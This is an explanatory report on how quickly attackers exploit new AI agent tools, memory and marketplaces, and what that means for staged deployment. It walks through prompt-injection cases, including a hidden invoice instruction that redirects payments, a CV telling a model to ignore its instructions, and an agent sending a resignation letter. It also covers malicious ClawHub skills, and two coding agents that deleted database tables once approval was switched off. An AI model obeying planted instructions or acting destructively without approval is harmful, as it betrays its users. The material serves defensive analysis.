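# How quickly attackers exploit new AI agent capabilities, and what this implies for staged deployment

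## New agent capabilities and the two ways attackers exploit them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can act as well as answer. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon replies with text, while an agent with a browser and a saved payment card can buy the ticket. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers add external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote together. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) instead emphasises autonomy, defining an agent as a system that pursues complex goals through its own actions with only loose human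 oversight.

A company that launches an agent, or a new feature for one, may be adding any of these:

- A tool, which gives the agent a new kind of action, such as running code or sending email.
- A permission, which widens the reach of tools the agent already has, say from one employee's mailbox to the whole company's.
- Memory, which carries information from one session into the next.
- A connector to another service, such as a calendar or a code repository. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software.
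- A marketplace of add-ons, through which strangers supply extra abilities.
- A more skilled model, which can do more with the same tools.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface, all the points at which an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or trigger an action. For example, if an agent has memory, a document it picks up in a routine web search can corrupt that memory and change what the agent does weeks later in an unrelated session. The claim is probably too strong as a general rule, because a developer who replaces the model can train the new one to resist attacks that fooled the old one. It holds well enough for tools, permissions, connectors and add-ons.

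### Attacks on an agent and attacks with an agent

Suppose a bookkeeper's agent reads incoming invoices and prepares payments. A fraudster emails an invoice with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details with the fraudster's own. The agent does so. This is an attack on an agent, meaning an attack that targets the agent, the software that runs it, or its user's data and accounts.

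Now suppose the fraudster subscribes to the same product and tells it to search the internet for small firms with out-of-date accounting servers and break into them. This is an attack with an agent, in which the attacker uses the agent as a tool against other people, who may never have heard of the product.

A single launch can enable both kinds of attack. If the developer adds the ability to run code, a planted instruction in the bookkeeper's inbox can do more damage, and the fraudster's own copy gets better at breaking into systems. Sometimes one attack leads to the other, as when an attacker hijacks a company's agent and then uses it against that company's customers.

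The two kinds of attack need different remedies because the user is the victim in one and the attacker in the other. The bookkeeper wants the attack to fail, so it helps to give the agent few permissions and have it ask before it pays anyone. Neither measure stops the fraudster with a subscription, because he will approve every step. To stop attackers like him, the developer has to screen customers, watch for suspicious accounts or train the model to refuse, and the firms with old servers have to update them. Refusal training does little for the bookkeeper, because changing a supplier's bank details is an ordinary request. Researchers also tend to study the two separately. Chu's survey, for example, covers threats to agents and leaves most human misuse of AI, such as writing malware or automating fraudulent email, to a separate literature.

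### The life of a software flaw

Most of what anyone has measured about the speed of attackers concerns ordinary software flaws, or vulnerabilities. The usual life of one runs like this:

1. A programmer introduces the flaw, normally by mistake, and the company ships it.
2. Someone discovers it. This may be the company, an outside researcher or an attacker.
3. An honest finder reports it to the company in private, and both keep quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the company works on a fix.
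4. The company releases the fix, or patch.
5. An authorised organisation publishes an entry for the flaw in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), ideally as part of the first public disclosure.
6. Attackers exploit the flaw.
7. Users install the patch, some at once and some much later.

This order is typical, but attackers can exploit a flaw at any time after they learn of it. The flaw is called a zero-day if they exploit it before a fix exists, and an n-day if they exploit it after the fix or details of the flaw become public. A public patch may itself help attackers by showing what it repairs.

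Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March, the company releases a patch and a CVE entry on 1 April, and one customer installs the patch on 20 April. If the first attack comes on 15 March, it is a zero-day attack, and no customer could have patched in time. If it comes on 6 April, five days after disclosure, it is an n-day attack, and this customer is exposed to it for two weeks.

Many measurements of exploitation speed start from a flaw's CVE entry because it gives the flaw an identifier and a publication date. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organisation that assigns an identifier should publish the full record within 24 hours of disclosing that identifier, and must do so within 72. The publication date is therefore usually close to public disclosure, but it doesn't show when someone found the flaw. The organisation should assign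 an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a patch may come before that date, after it or never.

A CVE entry also does not mean that anyone has attacked anything. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, security researcher Jerry Gamblin stressed that CVE is a naming system and that only a small fraction of entries call for urgent action. The catalogue is still growing quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports Gamblin's count from earlier in the year, which averaged 174 new entries a day, up from 132 in 2025.

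Defenders therefore also keep lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws that attackers have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the security company VulnCheck each maintain one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. A failed attack counts as exploitation, even one against a honeypot (a decoy system meant to attract attackers). Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does a researcher's demonstration code.

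### Prompt injection

The white text in the bookkeeper's invoice is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. The term dates from 2022. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains it for security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In his example, a recruiter's software gives an LLM an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the text of the CV. A candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's in one prompt, and may follow either.

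SQL injection, the older attack in the title, has a thorough fix. The attacker types commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a field meant only for data, such as a name. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the data to the database separately from the command, so that the database cannot treat the data as a command whatever it contains. Developers cannot separate the two this way in an LLM, which receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. They can only train it to give some parts of the text more weight than others. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

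Attacks on agents can do more harm because the model's next output may be an action. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. OpenAI built an automated LLM attacker that planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, though the user had done nothing careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of defence to the fact that the hostile text sits in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

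Prompt injection fits poorly into the life cycle of a software flaw, starting with the CVE entry. The CVE Program forbids organisations to refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI. But under its rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a filter that looks for planted instructions seems to be such a technique. The program's AI working group surveyed its members on which AI flaws deserve an entry, and the answers were surprisingly mixed, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). The AI chip and software maker NVIDIA wants entries for applications and frameworks, but not for the statistical behaviour of models.

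Vendors often issue no public warning when researchers report vulnerabilities in their agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal passwords and access keys through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. All three companies paid Guan a reward, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, reported 15 security issues to vendors. Two led to fixes with CVE identifiers, while vendors dismissed some of the others as intended behaviour. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which examined AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of vendors had no channel for receiving reports.

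There are a growing number of exceptions. The database GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing code, that let attackers extract private information by prompt injection. It has a CVE identifier, a list of affected versions and three fixed ones, which fits the life cycle. *AgentLens* (2026) lists several CVEs from 2026 in which attackers get in through planted text, such as instructions in a project's README file or comments in code that the agent retrieves. Identifiers tend to go to mistakes in the software around the model, which a programmer can find and fix, and usually not to the model's general tendency to follow planted text.

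That general weakness also has no single fix. After its tests, OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks it had found, strengthened the safeguards around it, and delivered the update to all Atlas users. The company expects to keep repeating this process and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers told 67 vendors about prompt injection flaws in email agents. The flaws were still open when the study appeared, even though 22 vendors had acknowledged the risk and the work had produced 16 CVE identifiers. The researchers withheld the identifiers to avoid guiding attackers to the flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) had already noted that embargoes are meant to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, but some AI flaws will not get a patch.

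David C advises limiting the damage, for instance by restricting an agent that is reading a stranger's text to the privileges that stranger would have. This protects the user, but it is a choice about how to set up the agent, so there is no version number to count.

The date of disclosure is the hardest part to pin down. The public has known about prompt injection in general since 2022, so a new agent launches with a publicly known weakness, and a particular exposure may begin when somebody changes a setting. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes an example from ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Three developers had switched off their coding agents' approval step on machines that held credentials for live company databases, and two of the agents deleted tables. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so no harm was done,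 but nothing in the set-up would have stopped the agents from deleting an important one. The exposure began when the agents first had database access without an approval step, and it would last until one of those conditions changed. No component was defective, so there was nothing to disclose. The account is anonymous and does not show how common such set-ups are.

The standard figures can miss prompt injections, even if attackers use them every day. A prompt injection without a CVE fails the first of CISA's conditions for its list, and one without a clear remedy fails the third. It may also fail the second, because CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, and an email can get an agent to forward somebody's tax documents without running any code. Attacks carried out with an agent are easier to trace in one respect, because the flaw in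 the victim's server often does have a CVE, but the entry need not record whether the attacker used an agent.

### Staged deployment and the question of speed

Staged deployment means first releasing a system to a few users or chosen groups, or with few permissions, and widening access later. The six agencies recommend a similar approach to organisations that adopt agents. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that they advise deploying agents step by step rather than on a large scale from the start, and the guidance itself would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Developers of the most capable agents, known as frontier agents, face the same choice, but their decision affects all their users at once.

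The question is whether evidence on how fast attackers and defenders act favours releasing agents slowly to few users or early to many. If attackers target a new agent within days but fixes take weeks, a narrow first stage keeps most users from being exposed before the fixes arrive. But if developers discover the important attacks only when real attackers use them, and can then protect every user overnight, a long, narrow stage mostly delays that discovery.

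Limiting a launch to a thousand users caps the number of people whose agents an attacker can hijack. It offers much less protection against attackers who use the agent themselves, because one criminal among the thousand can target victims anywhere. For these attacks, who gets access matters more than how many people do.

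## Time to exploit: what the figures measure and what they show

For years, security companies have measured how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. Most report a time to exploit, which is the date of the first known attack minus the date of some starting event. If a vendor releases a patch on 1 June and the first known attack comes on 11 June, the time to exploit is 10 days. If the attack came on 22 May instead, the time to exploit would be −10 days.

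Published time-to-exploit figures for the same year can differ widely. For 2018, one often-repeated figure is 756 days and another is 63 days. The two figures use different start and end events and cover different flaws.

### Dates and averages

Take an invented flaw with this history:

- 1 March: a researcher describes it on a blog.
- 10 March: the vendor releases a patch.
- 12 March: someone publishes working exploit code.
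- 13 March: the first attack takes place.
- 15 March: the CVE entry appears.
- 2 April: CISA adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs).

The first attack came 12 days after the blog post, 3 days after the patch and 2 days before the CVE entry, so the time to exploit is 12, 3 or −2 days, depending on the starting date. Counting from the CVE entry to CISA's listing gives 18 days. The negative figure is the easiest to misread, because several sources count a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it on or before the day of CVE publication. This flaw would qualify even though customers had already had a patch for three days.

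Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measures time to exploit from the patch's release. Most others measure from the date of the CVE entry, which is easier to look up. But a flaw can get its CVE identifier long after people know about it. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, gives the extreme case of CVE-1999-0145, which covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that records disclosure dates separately, and says it is common for a late CVE date to make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day.

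The end date is harder to establish. CISA publishes the date it listed a flaw, not the date of the first attack. Some analysts instead use the date exploit code was published, which can be much earlier. For a three-month period in late 2017, Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker's First-Mover Advantage* put the median time until exploit code was available at 5.5 days. But attackers often don't use published code. Mandiant looked at flaws disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit or demonstration, and 72% of them had no known use in attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

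Organisations also disagree about what counts as an attack. CISA counts a failed attempt against a decoy system. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (Condon, Fewer and Beek, 2024) explains that the security company stopped counting attempts against decoys, for flaws from 2023 onwards, unless there was good evidence that the attack had worked. The company had seen too many reports of "mass exploitation" that turned out to be people sending demonstration code to the whole internet, including to systems where it could not run.

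A few very slow cases can pull a mean far above the median. Tenable found that working exploit code appeared an average of 21 days after CVE publication, but the median was three days. Very early attacks can pull the mean down. If attackers exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though the patch came first in nine of the ten cases.

### The main series

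Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). *The find-fix asymmetry*, a blog post by xm4ch1ne (2026), lists 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023, but wrongly calls them medians. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

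Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) covers only flaws that score 7 or more out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. It measures the time from publication to CISA's listing, which is only an indirect measure of when the first attack happens. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers every flaw the company added to its own, much larger KEV list. The Zero Day Clock is a public website built by Sergej Epp, security chief at the vendor Sysdig. According to its *Methodology*, it combines CISA's list with VulnCheck's and sorts the flaws by the year in their CVE identifier.

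| Series | Counts from | Counts to | Flaws included | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known attack | Flaws it tracked as exploited | Mean: 63 (2018–19), 44 (2020), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimate) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Severity 7–10, published in the year studied, later listed by CISA | Median: 8.5 (2024), 5.0 (2025). Mean: 61.0, then 28.5 |
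| Garrity | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Everything new on VulnCheck's list, however old the flaw | Median: 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | Listing date or, for many older flaws, the date of exploit code | Exploited flaws, by year of CVE identifier | Median: 771 (2018), 485, 231, 68, 68, 5.3 (2023), 0.5, 0, 0 (2026) |

All four series fall, but some of the declines would have appeared even if attackers had not changed. The agreement among the series is therefore weaker than it looks, though vendors often present it as strong.

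### Two figures for 2018

A post on the blog Hive Security gives 756 days as the time from CVE disclosure to active exploitation in 2018. The number almost certainly comes from the Zero Day Clock, although the Clock's table gives a 2018 median of 771 days, as does an early write-up of the site in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The Clock's figures change as its data and rules do. For 2021, Resilient Cyber has 84 days and the table now has 68. The 756 days are therefore probably the same 2018 median, taken on a different day.

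The end date explains most of the gap. The choice of average makes the gap harder to explain, because Mandiant's figure of 63 is a mean, and means are usually higher than medians in this sort of data.

CISA's list opened in November 2021. Suppose a flaw got its CVE entry on 1 July 2018, attackers used it a week later, and CISA included it when the list opened. Treating the listing date as the date of the attack gives a time to exploit of about 1,220 days instead of 7. The same error gives about 850 days for a flaw published on 1 July 2019, about 490 for 2020, and about 120 for 2021. Using listing dates can therefore make the time to exploit appear to fall by about a year with each publication year, even if attackers got no faster.

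The Clock partly corrects for this. For flaws published before 2022, if the lists give no earlier date, it uses the date on which exploit code appeared in another VulnCheck database. That is presumably why its 2018 median is 771 days rather than over a thousand. The early figures therefore mix listing dates with exploit-code dates, neither of which is the date of an attack. Under an earlier description of its method, the Clock also counted demonstration code posted on GitHub, which it has since excluded. Jericho had complained that the site gave two incompatible definitions of its measure. He concluded that the chart mainly showed skewed data, but admitted that this was nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. VulnDB competes with the Clock's data sources, but the problem with the listing dates is clear from the Clock's own account of its method.

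In *Think Fast*, Mandiant analysts Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) tried to date the attacks themselves, using 60 flaws from the start of 2018 to September 2019. Attackers had exploited 58% of them before a patch existed, so the median time to exploit was already negative. The other account puts the typical time for flaws exploited in 2018 at more than two years. Mandiant's measure is much closer to what "time to exploit" suggests, although the sample is small and leans towards attacks that a company like Mandiant would notice.

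A few very old flaws may account for most of the 63-day mean, unless Mandiant left them out of the calculation. The sample included flaws from 2010 and 2012 that attackers first exploited in 2019, and a single delay of nine years adds about 55 days to a mean taken over 60 flaws.

### Why recent flaws look faster

Two further biases affect nearly all of these figures, as a hypothetical example shows. On the same day every year, 100 flaws become public. Attackers never exploit 91 of each year's flaws, and they exploit the other nine −5, 0, 2, 10, 60, 150, 300, 500 and 900 days after they become public.

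The median time to exploit is 60 days only because the calculation excludes the 91 flaws that were not exploited. Attackers use four of the other nine within a month, which is 44% of the exploited flaws and 4% of all 100. A customer who wants to know the chance that a new flaw will be exploited within a month needs the 4% figure.

The other bias concerns time. An analyst who studies several years' flaws today has watched the older ones for longer:

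| Age of the flaws when counted | Exploited so far | Median | Mean | Exploited on or before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 | 60 days | 213 days | 22% |
| 2 years | 8 | 35 days | 127 days | 25% |
| 1 year | 7 | 10 days | 74 days | 29% |
| 100 days | 5 | 2 days | 13 days | 40% |

The slow cases among the newer flaws have not happened yet, which is the only reason the time to exploit appears to collapse and zero-days appear to surge from top to bottom. Once those flaws are three years old, their median will also be 60 days.

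This problem is severe in the Zero Day Clock. Its row for 2026 contains 44 flaws, with a median time to exploit of zero and a zero-day share of 68%. None of those flaws had been public for more than a few months. Garrity, working from one of the same lists, got a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026 and found that attackers exploited 23% of flaws on or before publication. The results differ mostly because the Clock groups flaws by the year they were numbered, while Garrity groups them by when attackers were first seen using them, so Garrity's 2026 figures include flaws from 2019.

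The same effect probably explains part of Rapid7's decline. The company published its report in March 2026, so flaws from December 2025 had about three months to reach CISA's list, while those from December 2024 had fifteen. If Rapid7 took both years' figures from the list as it stood in early 2026, the shorter window would lower the 2025 mean in particular. The mean did fall by more than half, while the median fell by three and a half days. CISA may also have started listing flaws faster, which would lower both numbers even if the attacks had not changed.

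Mandiant changed its sample between its early and later studies. The 2018–19 study included any flaw that attackers exploited in that period, even one from 2010. The 2023 study, published in October 2024, covered 138 flaws disclosed in 2023, so it could not record a delay longer than about 22 months. This change must account for some of the drop in time to exploit from 63 days to 5.

A better way to compare years is to count the flaws attackers exploited within a fixed window, such as 31 days after disclosure, using only flaws that have been public for at least that long. In the invented example, this count is four in every row.

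### What has sped up and what has held steady

Garrity provides such a count. Roughly 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 became known exploited vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. (The earlier figures are evidently for half-years too, since Garrity groups the flaws that way.) The 2026 count will rise a little, because evidence of attacks often surfaces late. But there is no sign of a jump while AI tools for finding flaws were improving quickly.

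VulnCheck added 495 KEVs to its list in those six months, 10% more than in the six months before, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. New KEVs were equal to 1.4% of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Attackers are still exploiting slightly more flaws than before, so the lower ratio doesn't show that they are losing interest. Nor is it the share of new CVEs that have been exploited, since many of the KEVs have CVE entries from earlier years. Garrity cautions that attackers may yet exploit more of the recent flaws.

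The share of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) that attackers exploited on or before CVE publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. It was 27% in 2023 and 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck, so there is no clear trend.

The only figure in Garrity's report that suggests faster attackers is the median, which fell from 120 days to 80. A chart in the full edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), helps to explain the fall. It gives one set of counts for 2026 and another that appears to cover 2025. If so, 38% of the 2025 KEVs and 39% of the 2026 ones had evidence of exploitation before publication or within 31 days after it. The share of flaws more than two years old changed more, from 26% of the KEVs in 2025 to 19% in the first half of 2026. The median fell largely because these old flaws made up a smaller share of the additions to the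 list, and old flaws can be added whenever somebody reviews past attacks.

Mandiant's data on patched flaws show a similar pattern. Of all the flaws in its 2018–19 sample, attackers exploited 12% within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. Since 42% of the sample were n-days, that is about 29% of n-days within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) gives 29% within a week and 56% within a month. With only about 25 n-days in the early sample and 41 in the later one, the drop in the monthly figure means little, but the share of n-days exploited in the first month does not seem to have risen. Slow exploitation did become rarer. Only two of the 2023 n-days took more than six months to be exploited, compared with at least a quarter of exploited flaws in earlier years, though here too the restriction to flaws disclosed in 2023 removed some slow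 cases.

Some attackers were already very fast in 2018 and 2019. They exploited two of the flaws in Metrick and colleagues' sample within hours of the patch, and attacked nine flaws, in seven products, on a large scale within two days of exploit code becoming public. Condon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Rapid7's median time from disclosure to exploitation had been under ten days for several years. Rapid7 chose those flaws for their likely impact on many organisations, so the median describes serious flaws rather than typical ones.

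The best evidence of a real change concerns zero-days. Their share of Mandiant's sample rose from 58% in 2018–19 to 61–62% in the following years and 70% in 2023. CPO Magazine points out that some of this rise may come from defenders catching zero-day attacks that would once have gone unnoticed. The absolute number has levelled off. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. VulnDB's count for 2024 was 89. The Zero Day Clock had 320 at the time of Jericho's critique, because many more flaws count as zero-days when the test is exploitation before the CVE date instead of before the patch.

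Rapid7 reports the steepest growth. Its count of serious flaws that attackers exploited in the year of publication rose from 7 in 2022 to 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. It is hard to believe that attacks really grew twentyfold from 2022 to 2025. The Clock, despite its faults with dates, lists 450 exploited flaws with identifiers from 2022 and 483 from 2025. Its totals should be higher than Rapid7's because it includes less severe flaws and VulnCheck's longer list, but they should also have grown much more if attacks had increased twentyfold. Rapid7 probably recorded a much smaller share of the 2022 cases than of later ones. The doubling from 2024 to 2025 may be partly real.

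Most of the fall in the Clock's median, from 771 days to 68, took place between the 2018 and 2021 flaws, before chatbots that could write useful code were widely available. That timing does not fit some press coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's article about the Clock, *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*, which credits AI with the whole decline. Kutscher, who has access to Mandiant's investigations, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. That assessment does not cover what newer models have done since.

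Nearly everyone who publishes these figures sells something that a short time to exploit makes more attractive. Mandiant, Rapid7 and Tenable sell security services or software, VulnCheck and VulnDB's owner Flashpoint sell data about flaws, and Epp's employer sells cloud security. I would not infer that the numbers are invented, and the methods are open enough to show where most of the distortion arises. But the headlines tend to be alarming. Rapid7 says the "predictive window has collapsed", based on the doubling in exploited flaws, the shorter time to CISA's listing and a fall in the number of high-risk flaws that attackers had not yet used. "Collapsed" is a strong word for a fall in the median time to listing from 8.5 days to 5. Garrity is an exception, arguing that fears about AI-assisted discovery exceed the evidence, although VulnCheck would presumably gain from those fears.

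### A small share of flaws, and much of the harm

The 495 KEVs were 1.4% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, which implies a total of about 35,000. About 200 of those, or roughly 0.6%, were known to be exploited within 31 days. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but even if observers missed four out of five exploited flaws, it would be about 3%. "Attackers now need only days" is a fair description of these exploited flaws, but a randomly chosen CVE will very likely never be exploited.

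The few flaws that attackers do exploit can still cause a great deal of damage. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, more than through any other method. The three flaws it encountered most often that year were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, so organisations running those products were at risk even though attackers ignored thousands of other CVEs.

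Defenders are only moderately good at predicting which flaws belong to the 0.6%. Media coverage is a poor guide, since 58% of the flaws from 2023 that received it had no known exploitation. Many companies rely on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw. Rapid7 found 338 flaws in 2024 that scored 0.7 or higher and had not yet been exploited, but only 65 in 2025. Rapid7 concludes that attackers now exploit high-scoring flaws before defenders can act on the scores. The drop may instead reflect lower scores, because the average for serious flaws fell sharply over the same year and fewer would have reached 0.7 in any case.

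How soon attackers exploit a flaw seems to depend more on how easy it is to exploit than on how much attention it gets. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023. One, in a payments plugin for WordPress sites, was simple to exploit, and attackers ran automated campaigns against it soon after an exploit became available. The other, in the software of Fortinet's network security devices, got immediate publicity and public exploit code, but attackers took much longer to use it because they first had to defeat several layers of memory protection.

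## How soon newly launched agents are attacked

Time-to-exploit figures start from the disclosure or repair of one flaw. For a new agent it is more natural to count from the launch, but people then use "time to attack" for several different intervals:

- Launch to first public demonstration, when researchers show that an attack would work.
- Launch to first confirmed malicious use, when somebody attacks people who never agreed to a test.
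- Disclosure of a particular flaw to its exploitation, which may begin years after the launch.

An attack can come soon after a flaw is disclosed but long after the product launched. In March 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building agents, about a day after the flaw's disclosure. Langflow had existed since at least 2024.

OpenClaw and Langflow have the best-documented histories. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Strangers publish add-ons for it, called skills, on its marketplace, ClawHub. Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's browser agent.

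| Product and weakness | Launch | Public demonstration or disclosure | First confirmed malicious use | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, malicious add-ons | By 6 January 2026 | | 27–29 January 2026 | Automated screening from about February 2026, still incomplete in May |
| OpenClaw, stored credentials | 24 November 2025 | | By 16 February 2026 | |
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | 24 November 2025 | 1 February 2026 | | Shortly before disclosure |
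| Claude for Chrome, forged clicks | 2025 | July 2026 | | |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | By 2024 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Version 1.9.0 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-5027 | By 2024 | After a private report in January 2026 | By June 2026 | Version 1.9.0 |

An empty cell means that there is no documented date, which does not prove that nothing happened.

### OpenClaw and its marketplace

The programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, and renamed it several times over the next ten weeks. The guide to its marketplace, OpenClaw's *ClawdHub* (2026), dates from 6 January. On 30 January, Willison (2026) called the agent the hottest project in AI in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It was then two months old, and more than 114,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

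Attackers uploaded the first known malicious add-ons in the same week. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub*, at least 14 appeared between 27 and 29 January, disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing wallets.

That is 64 days after the agent's launch and 21 days after the marketplace guide. Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, reports in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (2026) that exploitation began within 72 hours of "widespread adoption". All three numbers can be right because they count from different events. Cheek counts from when OpenClaw went viral in late January, which has no exact date. If the early weeks really were quiet, attackers responded to the growth in users rather than to the release. But few people were looking for attacks on an obscure hobby project in December,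 so some may have gone unnoticed.

The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 add-ons in the marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those apparently belonged to one campaign. Most used an old technique, in which a professional-looking listing told the user to install a "prerequisite" that was actually malware. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. One add-on, disguised as a weather tool, targeted the agent's own configuration file instead.

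The attackers had to invent very little, because they already had the malware and the same trick had worked in other software add-on marketplaces. Publishing on ClawHub also took little effort. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that it required only a short description file and an account more than a week old, with no check of the publisher's identity. The age requirement would have delayed attackers by about a week, and only if they didn't already have an old enough account.

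A few early attackers published most of the malicious add-ons counted in the marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a tally of at least 1,184 by 5 February, which came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 in a snapshot of the marketplace from 20 April, and two accounts had published 88% of them. One person with a script can upload hundreds of near-identical packages in an afternoon, so counts of add-ons make the attack look broader than it was.

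They also don't show how many people lost anything. Download numbers are unreliable because the attackers inflated them to rank their add-ons above the real ones. The clearest record of a victim is OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), a 16 February entry in the organisation's incident monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated. The entry describes malware that copied a user's OpenClaw configuration, including sensitive credentials. According to the entry, criminals may later build malware modules specifically for agents, which suggests that this malware was general-purpose and happened to pick up the agent's files. The entry doesn't link the theft to ClawHub.

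The agent's own code also had a flaw, CVE-2026-25253. If a user opened a malicious web page, the page could obtain the token that gave access to OpenClaw, switch off its safety controls and run commands on the user's computer. The CVE entry was published on 1 February (GCVE, 2026), and University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) says that a fixed version came out shortly before disclosure. As of 3 February, CISA had recorded demonstration code for the flaw but no attacks. Cheek lists the flaw among the methods that several criminal groups were using by 19 February. If that is right, attackers exploited it within 18 days of the entry's publication, but the claim comes from a single vendor, and the only other evidence, CISA's record, is from more than two weeks earlier.

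Attackers adapted after ClawHub added automated screening. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May, and Unit 42 (2026) describes five malicious add-ons that ClawHub had not blocked. Two repeated the January trick from a new server, and another hid its malware in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. The remaining two are more interesting because they carried no malware at all:

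- One posed as a financial adviser. It had the agent recommend banks and brokers through links that earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommendations after installation.
- The other instructed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, in which the operator would buy first at the lowest price.

Unit 42 considers both techniques new. Recycled malware reached ClawHub within weeks, while schemes that relied on the agent's judgement and spending power were discovered months later. These schemes may have existed earlier, because a biased recommendation is harder to spot than password-stealing malware, and a scanner built to find malicious code could easily miss it.

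### Langflow

Langflow is software for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. It often runs on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, and it stores keys for the databases and paid AI models that the agents use. Attackers have exploited some of Langflow's flaws very quickly and left others alone for months.

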